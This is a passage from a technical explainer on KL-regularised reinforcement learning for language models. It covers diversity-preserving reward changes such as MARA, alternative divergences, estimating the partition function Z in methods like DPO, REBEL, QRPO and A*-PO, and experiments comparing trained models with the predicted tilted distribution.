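GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy that changes the rewards, called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). They choose a threshold τ above which responses count as good, and an anchor z, the good response with the highest reference probability. They then look for a new reward r̄(y) that makes every good response as likely as the anchor. Setting the log-ratio of y and z to zero gives

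0 = log(π_ref(y)/π_ref(z)) + (r̄(y) − r(z))/β

and therefore

r̄(y) = r(z) + β·log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y))

Responses below the threshold keep their original rewards. Substituting r̄ into the exponential formula confirms the result, because the reference probability of y cancels:

π_ref(y)·exp(r̄(y)/β) = π_ref(z)·exp(r(z)/β)

For the prompt with correct answers at 30% and 10%, the anchor is the more common answer. At β = 0.5, MARA raises the rarer answer's reward from 1 to 1 + 0.5·log 3 ≈ 1.55. Each correct answer then gets 44% of the probability and the wrong answer gets 12%, compared with 62%, 21% and 17% without MARA. MARA therefore splits the probability evenly between the correct answers and also raises their total from 83% to 88%, because the larger reward increases their combined part of Z.

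The bonus is proportional to β, so it is often small. A response a thousand times rarer than the anchor gets a bonus of 0.69 at β = 0.1 and 0.007 at β = 0.001.

In practice, the algorithm picks the anchor from each batch of sampled responses. A different anchor changes the rewards of all good responses by the same amount, so they remain equally likely, but their total probability changes. The threshold can be a constant if the range of rewards is known, or a high percentile of the sampled rewards if it isn't.

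In the simplest test, Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter language model, had to choose randomly between 1 and 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was right. Across several temperatures and random seeds, all but one of the successful runs with the ordinary KL penalty ended up giving only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which is more likely under the reference policy. The equal-reward formula does not fully explain this, because the optimum keeps the reference odds between the two numbers, and the runs that settled on 2 moved against those odds. With MARA, many runs still learned the format and gave the two numbers almost equally often.

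The results on creative questions are less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-1.7B with one reward model, then used a second one to score ten responses to each test prompt. They compared MARA with RLOO, a method that measures each sample's reward against the average reward of the other samples.

| Training | Score from the second reward model | Distinct responses out of ten |
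|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 ± 0.08 | 4.01 ± 0.25 |
| RLOO | 1.28 ± 0.10 | 3.88 ± 0.24 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 1.45 ± 0.10 | 4.14 ± 0.23 |
| MARA, reversed KL penalty | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 4.62 ± 0.26 |

The margins are standard errors. With the usual penalty, to which the exponential formula applies, the gain of 0.26 distinct responses over RLOO is about one standard error. A measure of how much the responses differ in meaning fell slightly, from 0.192 to 0.186. The reversed penalty did better, but its optimum belongs to a different family of distributions.

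They also added MARA to REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method for designing drug molecules, with a budget of 10,000 reward evaluations. On one task, the number of unique molecules with rewards above 0.80 rose from 6,569 to 6,834, but a count of structurally different groups of molecules fell from 67 to 59. On a harder task with a threshold of 0.85, the number of unique molecules above the threshold rose from 1,098 to 1,235.

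Finding more molecules from fewer groups is consistent with the formula, because MARA makes individual responses equally likely, not kinds of response. Suppose one proof has ten places where either of two wordings would do, and another has twenty. The first proof has about a thousand versions and the second about a million. If every version is equally likely, the second proof gets about a thousand times the total probability of the first. With no limit on length, there could be infinitely many correct responses, and the augmented Z would then be infinite. Real training is unlikely to come close to this, because it limits length and gives the bonus only to responses that the policy samples.

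If a program can tell kinds of solution apart, training can instead give them equal weight. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (D'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) does this for tasks such as graph colouring, where the checker returns which valid colouring a response contains. For each prompt, the method stores the first correct example of every solution the model finds and keeps training on the stored examples with equal weights, so a solution found once counts as much in this training as one found a hundred times. Adding this to a standard method raised both accuracy and diversity for models of three sizes in all five types of task. The method requires someone to define when two solutions differ, which is hard for tasks such as essay writing.

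### Training towards the filtered model

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) keep the filtered model as the target but change the divergence that training minimises. They blame the loss of diversity on the reverse KL, which penalises a model heavily for putting probability on responses the target excludes, but much less for missing some of the responses it includes.

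The forward KL, KL(filtered‖π), is finite for any policy that gives every correct response some probability. It splits exactly into two parts:

KL(filtered‖π) = −log s + KL(filtered‖π_c)

where s is the policy's success rate and π_c is the policy conditioned on being correct. The first part falls as the policy makes fewer errors, and the second as its mix of correct answers approaches the reference mix. Minimising this divergence with samples from the reference policy turns out to be a familiar procedure, rejection sampling fine-tuning: draw responses, discard the incorrect ones and train on the rest as ordinary examples.

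This differs from reversing the KL penalty, which gives the optimum with Λ above. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, for general rewards, the gradient of the objective with a reversed penalty is not the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target.

To move between the two directions, Kruszewski and colleagues use the α-divergence. With p for the filtered model and α between 0 and 1,

D_α(π, p) = (1 − Σ π(y)^α·p(y)^(1−α)) / (α(1 − α))

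Incorrect responses have p(y) = 0, so they drop out of the sum without making it infinite. The divergence approaches the forward KL as α goes to 0 and the reverse KL as α goes to 1. (This α is unrelated to the power used earlier for sharpening the reference policy.)

In a small example from their appendix, α determines how much a policy's success rate matters relative to its balance between correct responses. There are three possible responses, two of them correct, and the filtered model gives each correct one 50%. A balanced policy gives each correct response 33%, so it succeeds 66% of the time. A skewed policy gives them 80% and 10%, so it succeeds 90% of the time. As α approaches 0, the balanced policy is preferable because its divergence is lower (0.42, against 0.57 for the skewed one). At α = 0.5, the skewed policy is preferable (0.58 against 0.75). When α is close to 1, the preference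 depends almost entirely on the success rate, and at α = 0.99 the skewed policy's divergence is 10.3, against 34.1 for the balanced one.

During training, each sampled response receives an artificial reward of

(p(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1

with a cap of 10. An incorrect response gets −1. At α = 0.25, a correct response that the policy gives a tenth as often as the target gets 4.6, while one that it gives twice as often gets −0.4, even though it is correct. At α = 0.999, both get almost exactly 0, so the reward only separates right from wrong.

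They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a seven-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The table gives the average single-attempt success rate on 200 held-out problems and the proportion of those problems solved at least once in 256 attempts.

| Training | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
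| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

With α = 0.25, the model solved seven problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, and lost three that the original had solved. With α = 0.999, it gained six and lost 16. The low setting preserves rare proofs, but its success rate on a single attempt is almost ten percentage points lower.

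The comparison with GRPO is weaker evidence about the reverse KL than it might seem, because the GRPO run with the large loss of coverage had no KL penalty and so was not training towards a tilted distribution. The run with β = 0.1 came within three problems of the best coverage in the table and within 1.3 points of that model's single-attempt rate. It also chose among lemmas slightly more evenly than the α = 0.25 model, with an entropy of 3.94 against 3.87. An ordinary KL penalty therefore achieved much of what the new divergence did. None of the runs came close to the filtered model, which would succeed on every attempt at any problem that the reference policy can solve.

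Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from one task and one model, and that training is unstable at low α without the cap. They add that weaker adherence to the checker matters little for theorem proving but could matter more if the checker enforces a policy on model behaviour.

Other researchers have also changed the divergence. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, consider this a neglected remedy for the drop in success over many attempts. Dymetman reports that the group's alternatives to the reverse KL improved success on both single and repeated attempts. Sampling from the target is impractical, so *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) approximates the forward KL by using a squared error to fit the policy's distribution over a group of samples to the target.

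GX-Chen and colleagues doubt that the direction of the divergence is the main cause. The reverse KL's reputation for ignoring parts of a target comes from simple approximations, such as fitting one bell curve to a distribution with two humps. A flexible enough policy reaches the same target under either direction. Kruszewski and colleagues in effect reply that real networks have limited flexibility and that the path of training matters too, but they have not separated these causes. They suggest raising α gradually during training. If the final model is still more diverse than one trained at high α throughout, the path matters.

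### Should the reference model's preferences survive?

MARA makes all good responses equally likely, while the filtered model keeps the reference policy's proportions among the correct ones. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) also pushes correct responses towards equal probability, and contrasts this with a method that preserves the previous policy's proportions.

The main argument for keeping the proportions is that a right-or-wrong reward contains no information about which correct answer is better. Korbak and colleagues interpret KL-regularised fine-tuning as Bayesian inference, in which evidence that fits two hypotheses equally well leaves their relative odds unchanged. The filtered model is also closer to the reference policy than any other policy that always answers correctly, so it changes only what the reward requires.

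The reference policy's probabilities also reflect qualities that the checker doesn't measure. A checker that reads only the final answer gives the same reward to a clear solution and to one that switches between languages before reaching the right number. A reference policy trained on good writing makes the second far less likely. MARA would remove that difference in probability, as well as any difference in graded rewards above its threshold.

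However, a response may be rare only because few people wrote that way in the training data. The reference policy may also have little variety to preserve. D'Aliberti and colleagues tested seven leading models on problems with up to 355 valid solutions, and all of them behaved as if they had fewer than 1.5 equally common solutions to choose from. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol coloured every graph correctly in eight attempts at each of 128 problems, but gave an average of only 1.16 different colourings per problem. If a developer used such a model as the reference policy and rewarded only correctness, the optimal policy would repeat its correct solutions just as much at every β.

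Multiplying MARA's bonus by a fraction c between 0 and 1 partly evens out the probabilities of equally rewarded good responses, making them proportional to π_ref(y)^(1−c). With c = 0.5, correct answers that start at 30% and 10% end up at a ratio of 1.7 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 originally and 1 to 1 with the full bonus.

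## How do training methods cope with a partition function they cannot compute?

The formula for π* gives every response a target. In logarithms,

log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) = r(y)/β − log Z

so a developer could take any stored response, compute the right side and train the network until its own log-ratio matches. With a squared error, the loss is

(β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − (r(y) − β log Z))²

This is ordinary regression. It works with responses from any source, including those written by people or generated by an older model, and π* has zero loss on all of them. Every term in the loss is easy to compute except Z.

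### Why samples usually underestimate Z

The obvious way to estimate Z is to draw n responses from the reference policy and average exp(r/β). This estimator is unbiased, but a single estimate can be badly wrong because the responses that contribute most of Z may be too rare to appear among the n drawn.

Suppose correct responses earn a reward of 1 and incorrect ones 0, the base success rate is 0.001, and β = 0.05. Z is then about 485,000, nearly all of it from correct responses. A sample of eight responses contains no correct one 99.2% of the time, and the estimate of Z is then exactly 1, which is far too low. Most of the remaining samples contain one correct response and give an estimate of about 61 million, which is far too high.

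If the estimate of Z is too low, every training target is too high. With Z estimated at 1, the target for an incorrect response is its original probability, when it should be 485,000 times lower. If a correct response appears later in training, its target is 485 million times its original probability instead of 1,000 times. No policy can meet that target for all the correct responses, because their total probability starts at 0.001 and can grow at most 1,000-fold.

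Graded rewards have the same problem. Suppose rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 1, and β = 0.1. The true soft value is 5. The best of eight samples typically has a reward of about 1.4, so the estimated soft value is about 1.2. The target log-ratio for that best response is then about +2, when it should be −36. Even a million samples would raise the estimate only to about 3.5.

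### How many samples would be enough?

For Gaussian rewards, the error has a simple formula. If r has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of exp(r/β) is exp(μ/β + σ²/2β²), and the average of its square is exp(2μ/β + 2σ²/β²). The second divided by the square of the first is exp(σ²/β²). The variance of exp(r/β), relative to its squared mean, is therefore exp(σ²/β²) − 1, and averaging n samples divides it by n. A small relative error in Z is the same as an absolute error in log Z, so the standard deviation of the estimated soft value is

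β·√((exp(σ²/β²) − 1)/n)

Matrenok and colleagues derive this formula and note that it holds only when n is well above exp(σ²/β²). For σ = 1 and β = 0.1, that number is exp(100), about 2.7 × 10⁴³, which they round to the 10⁴⁰ mentioned earlier.

But the variance overstates how many samples are needed. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, under fairly general conditions, about exp(KL) samples are necessary and sufficient to estimate an average under one distribution from weighted samples of another. KL is the divergence of the target distribution from the one that supplies the samples, which here is KL(π*‖π_ref). For Gaussian rewards this gives exp(σ²/2β²), which is the lower threshold from the random energy model and has half the exponent that the variance suggests.

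| σ/β | Samples for a 10% error in Z, by the variance formula | exp(KL) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 172 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 5,360 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 810,000 | 90 |
| 10 | 2.7 × 10⁴⁵ | 5 × 10²¹ |

The two columns differ because they depend on different parts of the bell curve. In the last row, most of Z comes from rewards about 10 standard deviations above the mean, while most of the variance comes from rewards about 20 standard deviations above it. A sample that contains none of the higher rewards can still give a good estimate of Z.

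The threshold of exp(KL) samples is approximate. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) points out that Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorems are more precise than the exp(KL) figure in their abstract. The theorems bound the error for sample sizes above and below exp(KL), and these bounds depend on how much log(π*/π_ref) varies under π*. With the numbers in the last row, their lower bound implies that an estimate of Z from 22,000 samples has less than a 5% chance of reaching even half the true value.

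With right-or-wrong rewards, far fewer samples are needed. The KL divergence of the tilted distribution is at most log(1/A₁), where A₁ is the base success rate, so exp(KL) is at most 1/A₁. A set of 1/A₁ samples contains at least one success about 63% of the time. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 100/A₁ samples when correct responses supply most of Z, but only a few when they supply little of it. For example, with A₁ = 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.1, the tilt hardly changes the distribution and Z is 1.022, so even a sample containing only failures gives an estimate just 2% too low.

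A developer cannot reliably tell from the sample whether it was large enough. If all the sampled responses fail, all the weights are equal and the estimated error is zero. In an example from Chatterjee and Diaconis, the estimated error stays fairly small for up to a million samples even though the estimate has not converged. They propose checking what share of the total weight comes from the largest single weight, and suggest trusting the estimate once the average share is below, say, 1%. They also show that this check fails when one outcome in N has half the target probability and all the others have equal weights, which is the situation for a prompt with a single rare correct response.

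### Comparing two responses

The difference between the targets of two responses to the same prompt does not contain Z. Write u(y) for β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), the quantity that should equal r(y) − β log Z. At the optimum,

u(y₁) − u(y₂) = r(y₁) − r(y₂)

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines this with a standard model of human choice, in which people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))). Replacing the rewards with u gives a loss that needs no reward model. When y₁ is the preferred response, the loss is

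log(1 + exp(−(u(y₁) − u(y₂))))

*REBEL* (2024) keeps the numerical rewards and fits their difference directly:

((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) − (u(y₁) − u(y₂)))²

REBEL's authors write η for the inverse temperature, and they apply the method in rounds, with the latest policy as the reference.

A loss that fits only the difference in u between responses does not determine the overall level of u. Suppose β = 0.1, the soft value is 0.7, and the training data contain two responses to a prompt, with rewards 0.9 and 0.5. Their correct targets are u = 0.2 and u = −0.2, so the first should become 7.4 times more likely and the second 7.4 times less likely. But the REBEL loss is also zero at u = −0.1 and u = −0.5, where both responses have become less likely. The probability taken from them goes to responses outside the data, and the loss does not control which ones.

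This could not happen if the data contained every possible response, because probabilities must sum to one, so getting all the differences right would also determine the level. But real datasets contain only a handful of responses per prompt. Matrenok and colleagues cite earlier work in which preference training lowered the probabilities of both responses in a pair and moved probability towards responses unlike any in the data.

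Sometimes the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses should fall. In one of Matrenok and colleagues' datasets, the preferred responses scored better than 91% of reference responses on average, and the rejected ones better than 45%. Under quantile rewards, a response must beat 77% of reference responses to gain probability at β = 0.1, and 95% at β = 0.01. Accordingly, their method, which uses the exact Z, raised the probability of the preferred responses at β = 0.1 but lowered the probability of both kinds at 0.01 and below. Without Z, a method lacks the information to determine which of these outcomes is right.

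DPO also discards the size of the reward gap between two responses. A program that passes 90% of its tests gets the same label whether it is compared with one that passes 89% or one that passes 10%. When human judgements vary, how often each response is chosen gives some information about the gap. When a reward model picks the winner, the same response wins every time, so the DPO loss keeps falling as u(y₁) − u(y₂) grows, and no finite difference minimises it.

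### Estimating the soft value before training

Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, estimate Z from samples anyway. Their method, A*-PO, has two stages. In the first, the reference policy writes eight responses to every training prompt, and the soft value is estimated as

V̂ = β₁·log(average of exp(r/β₁))

In the second stage, the policy in training writes one response per prompt, and the loss is the squared error from the start of this section:

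(β₂ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − (r(y) − V̂))²

The formula calls for the same β in both stages, but the first stage uses β₁ = 0.5 to make the estimate less noisy, and the second uses β₂ = 0.001 to let the policy move further. If one of the eight responses is correct, V̂ is 0.29, far below the soft value of 0.998 at β = 0.001 for a base success rate of one in eight. With V̂ = 0.29, the target log-ratio for a correct response is about 706, but no policy can raise the log-ratio of all correct responses above log 8 ≈ 2.1.

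The method can still work because the current policy generates the responses. For a sampled response y, a gradient step on the loss changes the network in proportion to

(r(y) − V̂ − β₂ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)))·∇log π(y)

where ∇log π(y) is the direction in parameter space that makes y more likely. Averaged over the policy's own responses, ∇log π(y) is zero, because raising some probabilities means lowering others. V̂ is the same for every response to the prompt, so it drops out of the average. An error in V̂ adds noise to the updates without changing their expected direction. Strictly, this holds only for the first step after each round of sampling, and Brantley and colleagues take a small number of steps.

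They trained models on 7,500 competition-style mathematics problems. The table gives results for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which answered 62.8% of the test problems correctly before training.

| Method | Accuracy on MATH500 | Training time (hours) | KL from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 74.4% | 20.5 | 0.133 |
| GRPO | 73.2% | 20.2 | 0.172 |
| REBEL | 74.6% | 14.7 | 0.124 |
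| A*-PO | 76.2% | 11.0 | 0.078 |

A*-PO reduces training time more clearly than it improves accuracy. On the two smaller models, it was within a point of the best method but never ahead. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and long responses, A*-PO averaged 21.6% on four sets of competition problems after 49 hours of training, compared with 21.5% for PPO after 88 hours and 21.0% for GRPO after 90 hours.

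Accuracy rose with the number of reference samples and levelled off at about eight. It also rose as β₁ fell from infinity, where V̂ is the average reward, to 1/8. Values below 1/8 push V̂ towards 1 for any prompt with at least one success, which Brantley and colleagues consider too optimistic an estimate of what the policy can reach. Dropping the prompts on which all eight samples failed cut training time by 28% without lowering accuracy.

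Their theoretical guarantee requires the base model to have a success rate of at least v on every prompt. It bounds how far the trained policy's reward falls short of the optimum, and the part of the bound due to estimating Z grows with the smaller of exp(1/β) − 1 and 1/v. Almost the same two quantities limit how much fine-tuning can raise the probability of a correct response.

### What happens when the responses are older than the policy?

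Errors in the estimate matter more when training reuses responses from an earlier version of the policy, because the terms in V̂ no longer cancel on average. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*. They drew 16 responses per prompt, estimated Z from them and fitted the regression over 16 successive batches of updates, then made the result the new reference policy. Training was very unstable and could collapse even at a much larger β. For right-or-wrong rewards, they found the same threshold as above. The targets become accurate only once the number of samples exceeds about 1/p, where p is the current success rate.

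Replacing the soft value with the average reward of the sampled responses worked much better. The developers of the Kimi K1.5 and K2 language models had already used this method. The soft value is always at least the average reward and can be far above it. When it is higher, all the targets are too high and imply probabilities that add up to more than one. The network therefore cannot match them all. Xu and colleagues show that the best it can do is exactly the optimum of the usual objective with an extra penalty on large relative changes in probability.

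The extra penalty matters most when successes are rare. At β = 0.05, the solution with this penalty raises a 10% success rate to 90% in one round, but a 1% success rate to only 38%. The tilted distribution would raise both above 99.999%. The penalty makes training more stable but slows progress on hard prompts, though later rounds can continue from the new policy.

On two sets of competition problems, a seven-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 19.6% on average, compared with 13.8% when trained with GRPO on equally old responses. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 44.0% and 32.2%. The comparison with GRPO is weak evidence about Z, because GRPO does not use it, and a more stable variant of GRPO also reached 44.0% on the larger model. The failure of the version with an estimated Z is more relevant.

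### Choosing rewards whose Z is known

Matrenok and colleagues avoid the estimate by changing the rewards. Their method, quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO), uses the quantile rewards q(y) described earlier, for which Z is β(exp(1/β) − 1) on every prompt. The loss is the squared error with this value filled in:

(β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − (q(y) − β log Z))²

Each response has its own target, so the method needs no pairs and works with stored responses.

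q(y) must be estimated from reference samples, so some sampling error remains. With n samples, the estimate's standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)/n), which is at most 0.5/√n at any β. For ten samples and q = 0.9 it is 0.095, while the Gaussian formula for the soft value at σ = 1 and β = 0.1 applies only with 10⁴³ samples or more. The estimated quantile is also correct on average, so its errors tend to cancel across prompts, whereas the logarithm of an estimated Z is too low on average.

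The noise is small compared with the rewards, but the target log-ratio is the reward term divided by β, so an error of 0.095 in q changes the log-ratio by about 1 at β = 0.1 and by 95 at β = 0.001.

For the coding experiment, Matrenok and colleagues started from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and used the fraction of tests passed as the reward. The table gives the average of this fraction on LeetCode problems.

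| Training | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 20.9 ± 0.5% |
| Supervised training on correct solutions | 18.8 ± 1.1% |
| SimPO (a variant of DPO that corrects for length) | 22.3 ± 1.4% |
| REBEL | 26.1 ± 1.8% |
| DPO | 30.2 ± 1.4% |
| QRPO | 32.7 ± 1.0% |

The QRPO paper attributes the method's lead to the information that other methods lose by comparing responses. That explanation fits only some of the results in the table. REBEL keeps more of this information than DPO because it uses the size of the reward gap, yet it scored four points lower. QRPO's lead of 2.5 points over DPO is also only about 1.5 times the combined margin of error.

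In the chat experiments, every method had a budget of 225 training runs. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a baseline model's, the length-adjusted win rates for the Llama model were 50.6% for QRPO, 49.2% for SimPO, 47.7% for DPO and 46.3% for REBEL. With a second dataset, QRPO led DPO by ten points. For a Mistral model the differences were small, and on one dataset QRPO, DPO and SimPO all scored 38.8%.

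The best QRPO chat models were trained with very rough quantile estimates. On one dataset, QRPO used a single reference response per prompt, so every estimated quantile was either 0 or 1, and on the other it used three. More reference responses helped when the training responses also came from the reference policy, but hardly helped when they came from a stronger model, because most of the stronger model's responses scored higher than every reference response.

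Matrenok and colleagues obtained their best chat results at β = 0.0003, where a response must beat about 99.8% of reference responses to gain probability. Nearly every training response therefore loses probability, and any improvement depends on the network generalising from worse responses to better ones. At small β they saw fast early progress followed by sharp degradation, and they advise against such settings when training must serve many tasks. Their good results therefore do not show that the models came close to the exact targets. They also point out that quantiles distinguish less between responses as the policy improves, since most of its responses then rank near the top of the reference distribution. Periodically replacing the reference policy would restore the differences.

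### Learning Z or requiring equal values

Another approach is to train a second, smaller network to predict log Z from the prompt. *FlowRL* (2025) takes this idea from generative flow networks, a family of models that learn to sample in proportion to a reward. (Its β multiplies the reward, so it is the inverse temperature.) For the tilted distribution, the loss is

(log Z_φ + log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β)²

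where Z_φ is the prediction, and training adjusts both networks to reduce it.

For a fixed policy, the best value of log Z_φ is the average of r/β − log(π/π_ref) over the training responses. If the responses come from the current policy, this average is J(π)/β, where J(π) is the policy's value of the objective. Since J(π) = β log Z − β·KL(π‖π*), the learned value is below log Z until the policy reaches π*. It starts at r̄/β, where r̄ is the average reward, and rises as the policy improves, so the second network has to fit a changing target. *GFlowRL* (2026) reports that the learned log Z acts mostly as noise for much of training and overwhelms the reward signal. The version without it has gradients about as large as GRPO's and is more stable.

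Z can also disappear from the loss if training compares several responses to one prompt. The KL-adjusted reward,

R(y) = r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

equals the soft value for every response at the optimum, so training can reduce the differences between the values of R within a group without knowing what they should equal. A method called AGRO minimises their variance. The variance of a group is half the average squared difference between two members drawn at random, so this amounts to applying REBEL's loss to all the pairs in the group.

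Gibbs-gap policy optimisation, which Zhang and Zhang developed, uses a different measure of inequality for a group of m responses:

β·log((1/m)·Σ exp(R_i/β)) − (1/m)·Σ R_i

This loss is never negative, by Jensen's inequality, and it is zero only when all the R_i are equal. For a group of four responses with one correct, β = 0.25 and a policy that still equals the reference, the values of R are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the loss is 0.67 − 0.25 = 0.42. When the policy generates its own responses, the average loss approaches the gap between J(π) and its maximum as the group size grows. Like the estimate of Z, the loss contains an average of exponentials, but R varies less as the policy nears the optimum, which makes the average easier to estimate.

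Zhang and Zhang tested how well the method tolerates old responses. When they raised the number of updates between sampling rounds from 8 to 128, its accuracy on mathematics problems held steady, while the accuracy of GRPO and AGRO declined. With a fixed set of stored responses, it was the most accurate of the three from the 160th update on. Like REBEL's loss, the method's loss does not fix the overall level of the sampled responses' probabilities, so it can be zero even when all of them have lost probability to responses outside the group.

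Supervised training with weights exp(r/β)/Z avoids this, because it only raises the probability of responses in the data. But it needs Z again, and the usual substitute is to scale the weights to average one within each prompt. Huang and colleagues do this with 32 candidate responses per prompt. If n₁ of them are correct and β is small, each correct one gets a weight of about 32/n₁. No weight can exceed 32, even where the formula gives an amplification of 1,000. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that scaling the weights this way does not reduce the number of samples required. Huang and colleagues train only on prompts with at least four correct and four incorrect candidates of the kinds they select, which keeps the weights moderate but excludes the hardest prompts.

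### Why PPO and GRPO do not need Z

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and GRPO never fit a target for each response. They estimate in which direction to change the network to increase the objective. In the identity J(π) = β log Z − β·KL(π‖π*), the first term does not depend on the policy, so its gradient is zero. The gradient of J is the average, over responses from the current policy, of

(r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − b)·∇log π(y)

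for any number b that is the same for all responses to the prompt. This is the A*-PO update with b in place of V̂.

Instead of the partition function, these methods need fresh responses, because the average is over the current policy. If an older version wrote the responses, each must be weighted by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one. Zhang and Zhang point out that this ratio is a product over tokens, so small differences accumulate. If the new policy makes every token 1% more likely, the ratio for a response of 1,000 tokens is about 21,000. PPO and GRPO clip such ratios, which reduces the noise but introduces a bias.

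The other is a good value for b, the baseline. Any constant gives the right gradient on average, but a poor one makes the updates so noisy that training needs many more samples. The usual choice is the policy's current average reward on the prompt. *BASIS* (Gong, Xu et al., 2026) compares the ways of estimating it. PPO trains a second network to predict it, GRPO averages the rewards of several responses to the same prompt, and REINFORCE++ uses one average for the whole batch of prompts, which takes little computation but does not account for how much the prompts vary in difficulty.

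Their own method takes the baseline from the exponential formula. Before training, the reference policy writes a set of responses to each prompt. The average reward of the tilted distribution is then approximately

Σ r·exp(r/β) / Σ exp(r/β)

over those responses. At each training step, Gong and colleagues refine these estimates using rewards from other prompts in the batch, and choose the β whose refined estimates best match the latest rewards. The chosen β generally falls as training proceeds, as it should if the policy moves from the reference towards higher rewards. With one new response per prompt, the squared error of their baseline was 69% lower than that of REINFORCE++, and also lower than that of GRPO with eight responses.

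Policy-gradient methods also make rare successes easier to find during training. By the exp(KL) rule, covering π* with samples from the current policy π takes about exp(KL(π*‖π)) draws. With a base success rate of 0.001 and a small β, that is about 1,000 draws at the start and about two once the policy succeeds half the time. But the first success has to come from a policy that rarely produces one. Until then, every sampled reward is 0, and a policy that starts at the reference stays there.

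## Do trained models reach the distribution the formula predicts?

Trained models usually do not reach π*. The identity J(π) = β log Z − β·KL(π‖π*) shows that a policy's objective is below its maximum, β log Z, by β times the policy's divergence from π*. A model may diverge from π* because training stopped early, in which case more updates would reduce the divergence, or because the network cannot represent π*, in which case some divergence would remain however long training lasted. The run may also have no KL penalty, as is common in training for mathematical reasoning, and then π* is not its target.

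A KL penalty in the code does not guarantee that π* is the target either. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, examined how software estimates the penalty from sampled tokens. The simplest estimate is log(π/π_ref). If the software subtracts it from the reward, the gradient is correct on average. If the software instead adds it to the loss and differentiates it, the average gradient is zero, so the penalty has no systematic effect. GRPO implementations usually put a different estimate in the loss:

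π_ref/π − 1 − log(π_ref/π)

The average of this expression is the KL divergence, but its average gradient is not the gradient of the KL divergence. For a one-token response, it is the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), so the optimum is the distribution that GX-Chen and colleagues derived for a reversed penalty, not the tilted distribution. When Shah and colleagues trained two models on mathematics problems, the version with correct gradients gave better results in mathematics and on science questions outside the training domain.

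### A direct measurement with few possible answers

A direct comparison with π* needs a task with few possible answers, because nobody can list all the essays or proofs a model might write. Song and Zhu built two such tasks. In one, the model chooses the next safety test for an office assistant from a set of eight. In the other, it chooses the next step in checking a heat-conduction problem from 12 steps arranged in a ring. The current test or step is the state, and the model can move to seven other states in the safety task and to four in the physics task. Each move earns a fixed reward that depends only on its destination, and the prompt does not show the rewards. After every round of training, Song and Zhu drew 4,096 answers from each state and counted how often the model chose each destination.

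Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter language model, was trained for eight rounds of four updates each. The training software subtracted the KL penalty from the reward, which gives the correct gradients. Each round used β = 0.375 and took the previous round's result as its reference. The values of 1/β add up over such rounds, so ideal training would end at the optimum for β = 0.375/8 ≈ 0.047 with the original model as reference.

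The actual changes were much smaller. For each task, Song and Zhu fitted one number, the factor by which the effective temperature exceeds the nominal one, and obtained 3.04 for the safety task and 3.45 for physics. Training had raised 1/β only about a third as far as eight ideal rounds would. In the safety task, the best destination has reward 1 and the next best have 0.75. Eight ideal rounds would multiply the odds of the best against one of the next best by exp(0.25/0.047), or about 207, but at the fitted temperature the multiplier is only 5.8.

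Given the fitted temperature and the untrained model's probabilities, the formula predicts the change in every transition probability. Across all eight rounds, the correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.76 in the safety task and 0.89 in the physics task.

Song and Zhu estimated the factor from the same rounds that they then compared with the prediction, which weakens the comparison as a test of the formula. The overall amount of change was not an independent prediction, but the comparison still tests which transitions gain probability, which lose it, and by how much relative to each other. One fitted number cannot by itself produce a match across the 56 possible transitions of the safety task. However, any training that works will make high-reward destinations more likely and low-reward ones less likely, which is enough to produce a positive correlation. The correlations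 therefore don't establish that the reweighting is exponential rather than some other increasing function of reward.

The factor gives better evidence about the cause of the gap. In further runs on the safety task, it was close to 1 when β was 1.5 or more, where each round requires a smaller change to the model. It also came close to 1 at β = 0.375 when Song and Zhu increased the product of the learning rate and the number of updates per round eightfold. In those runs, the model changed by roughly the amount the formula predicts at the nominal temperature. The shortfall in the main experiment therefore came mostly from stopping training early.

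They also tested a prediction that involves Z. Comparing two destinations from the same state removes Z, but comparing a move from state i to state j with the move back does not, because the two moves start from different states. Let T_ij and Q_ij be the probabilities of moving from i to j after and before training, u_i the reward for arriving at i, and Z_i the partition function for moves that start at i. The formula gives

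β log(T_ij/T_ji) = (u_j + β log Z_j) − (u_i + β log Z_i) + β log(Q_ij/Q_ji)

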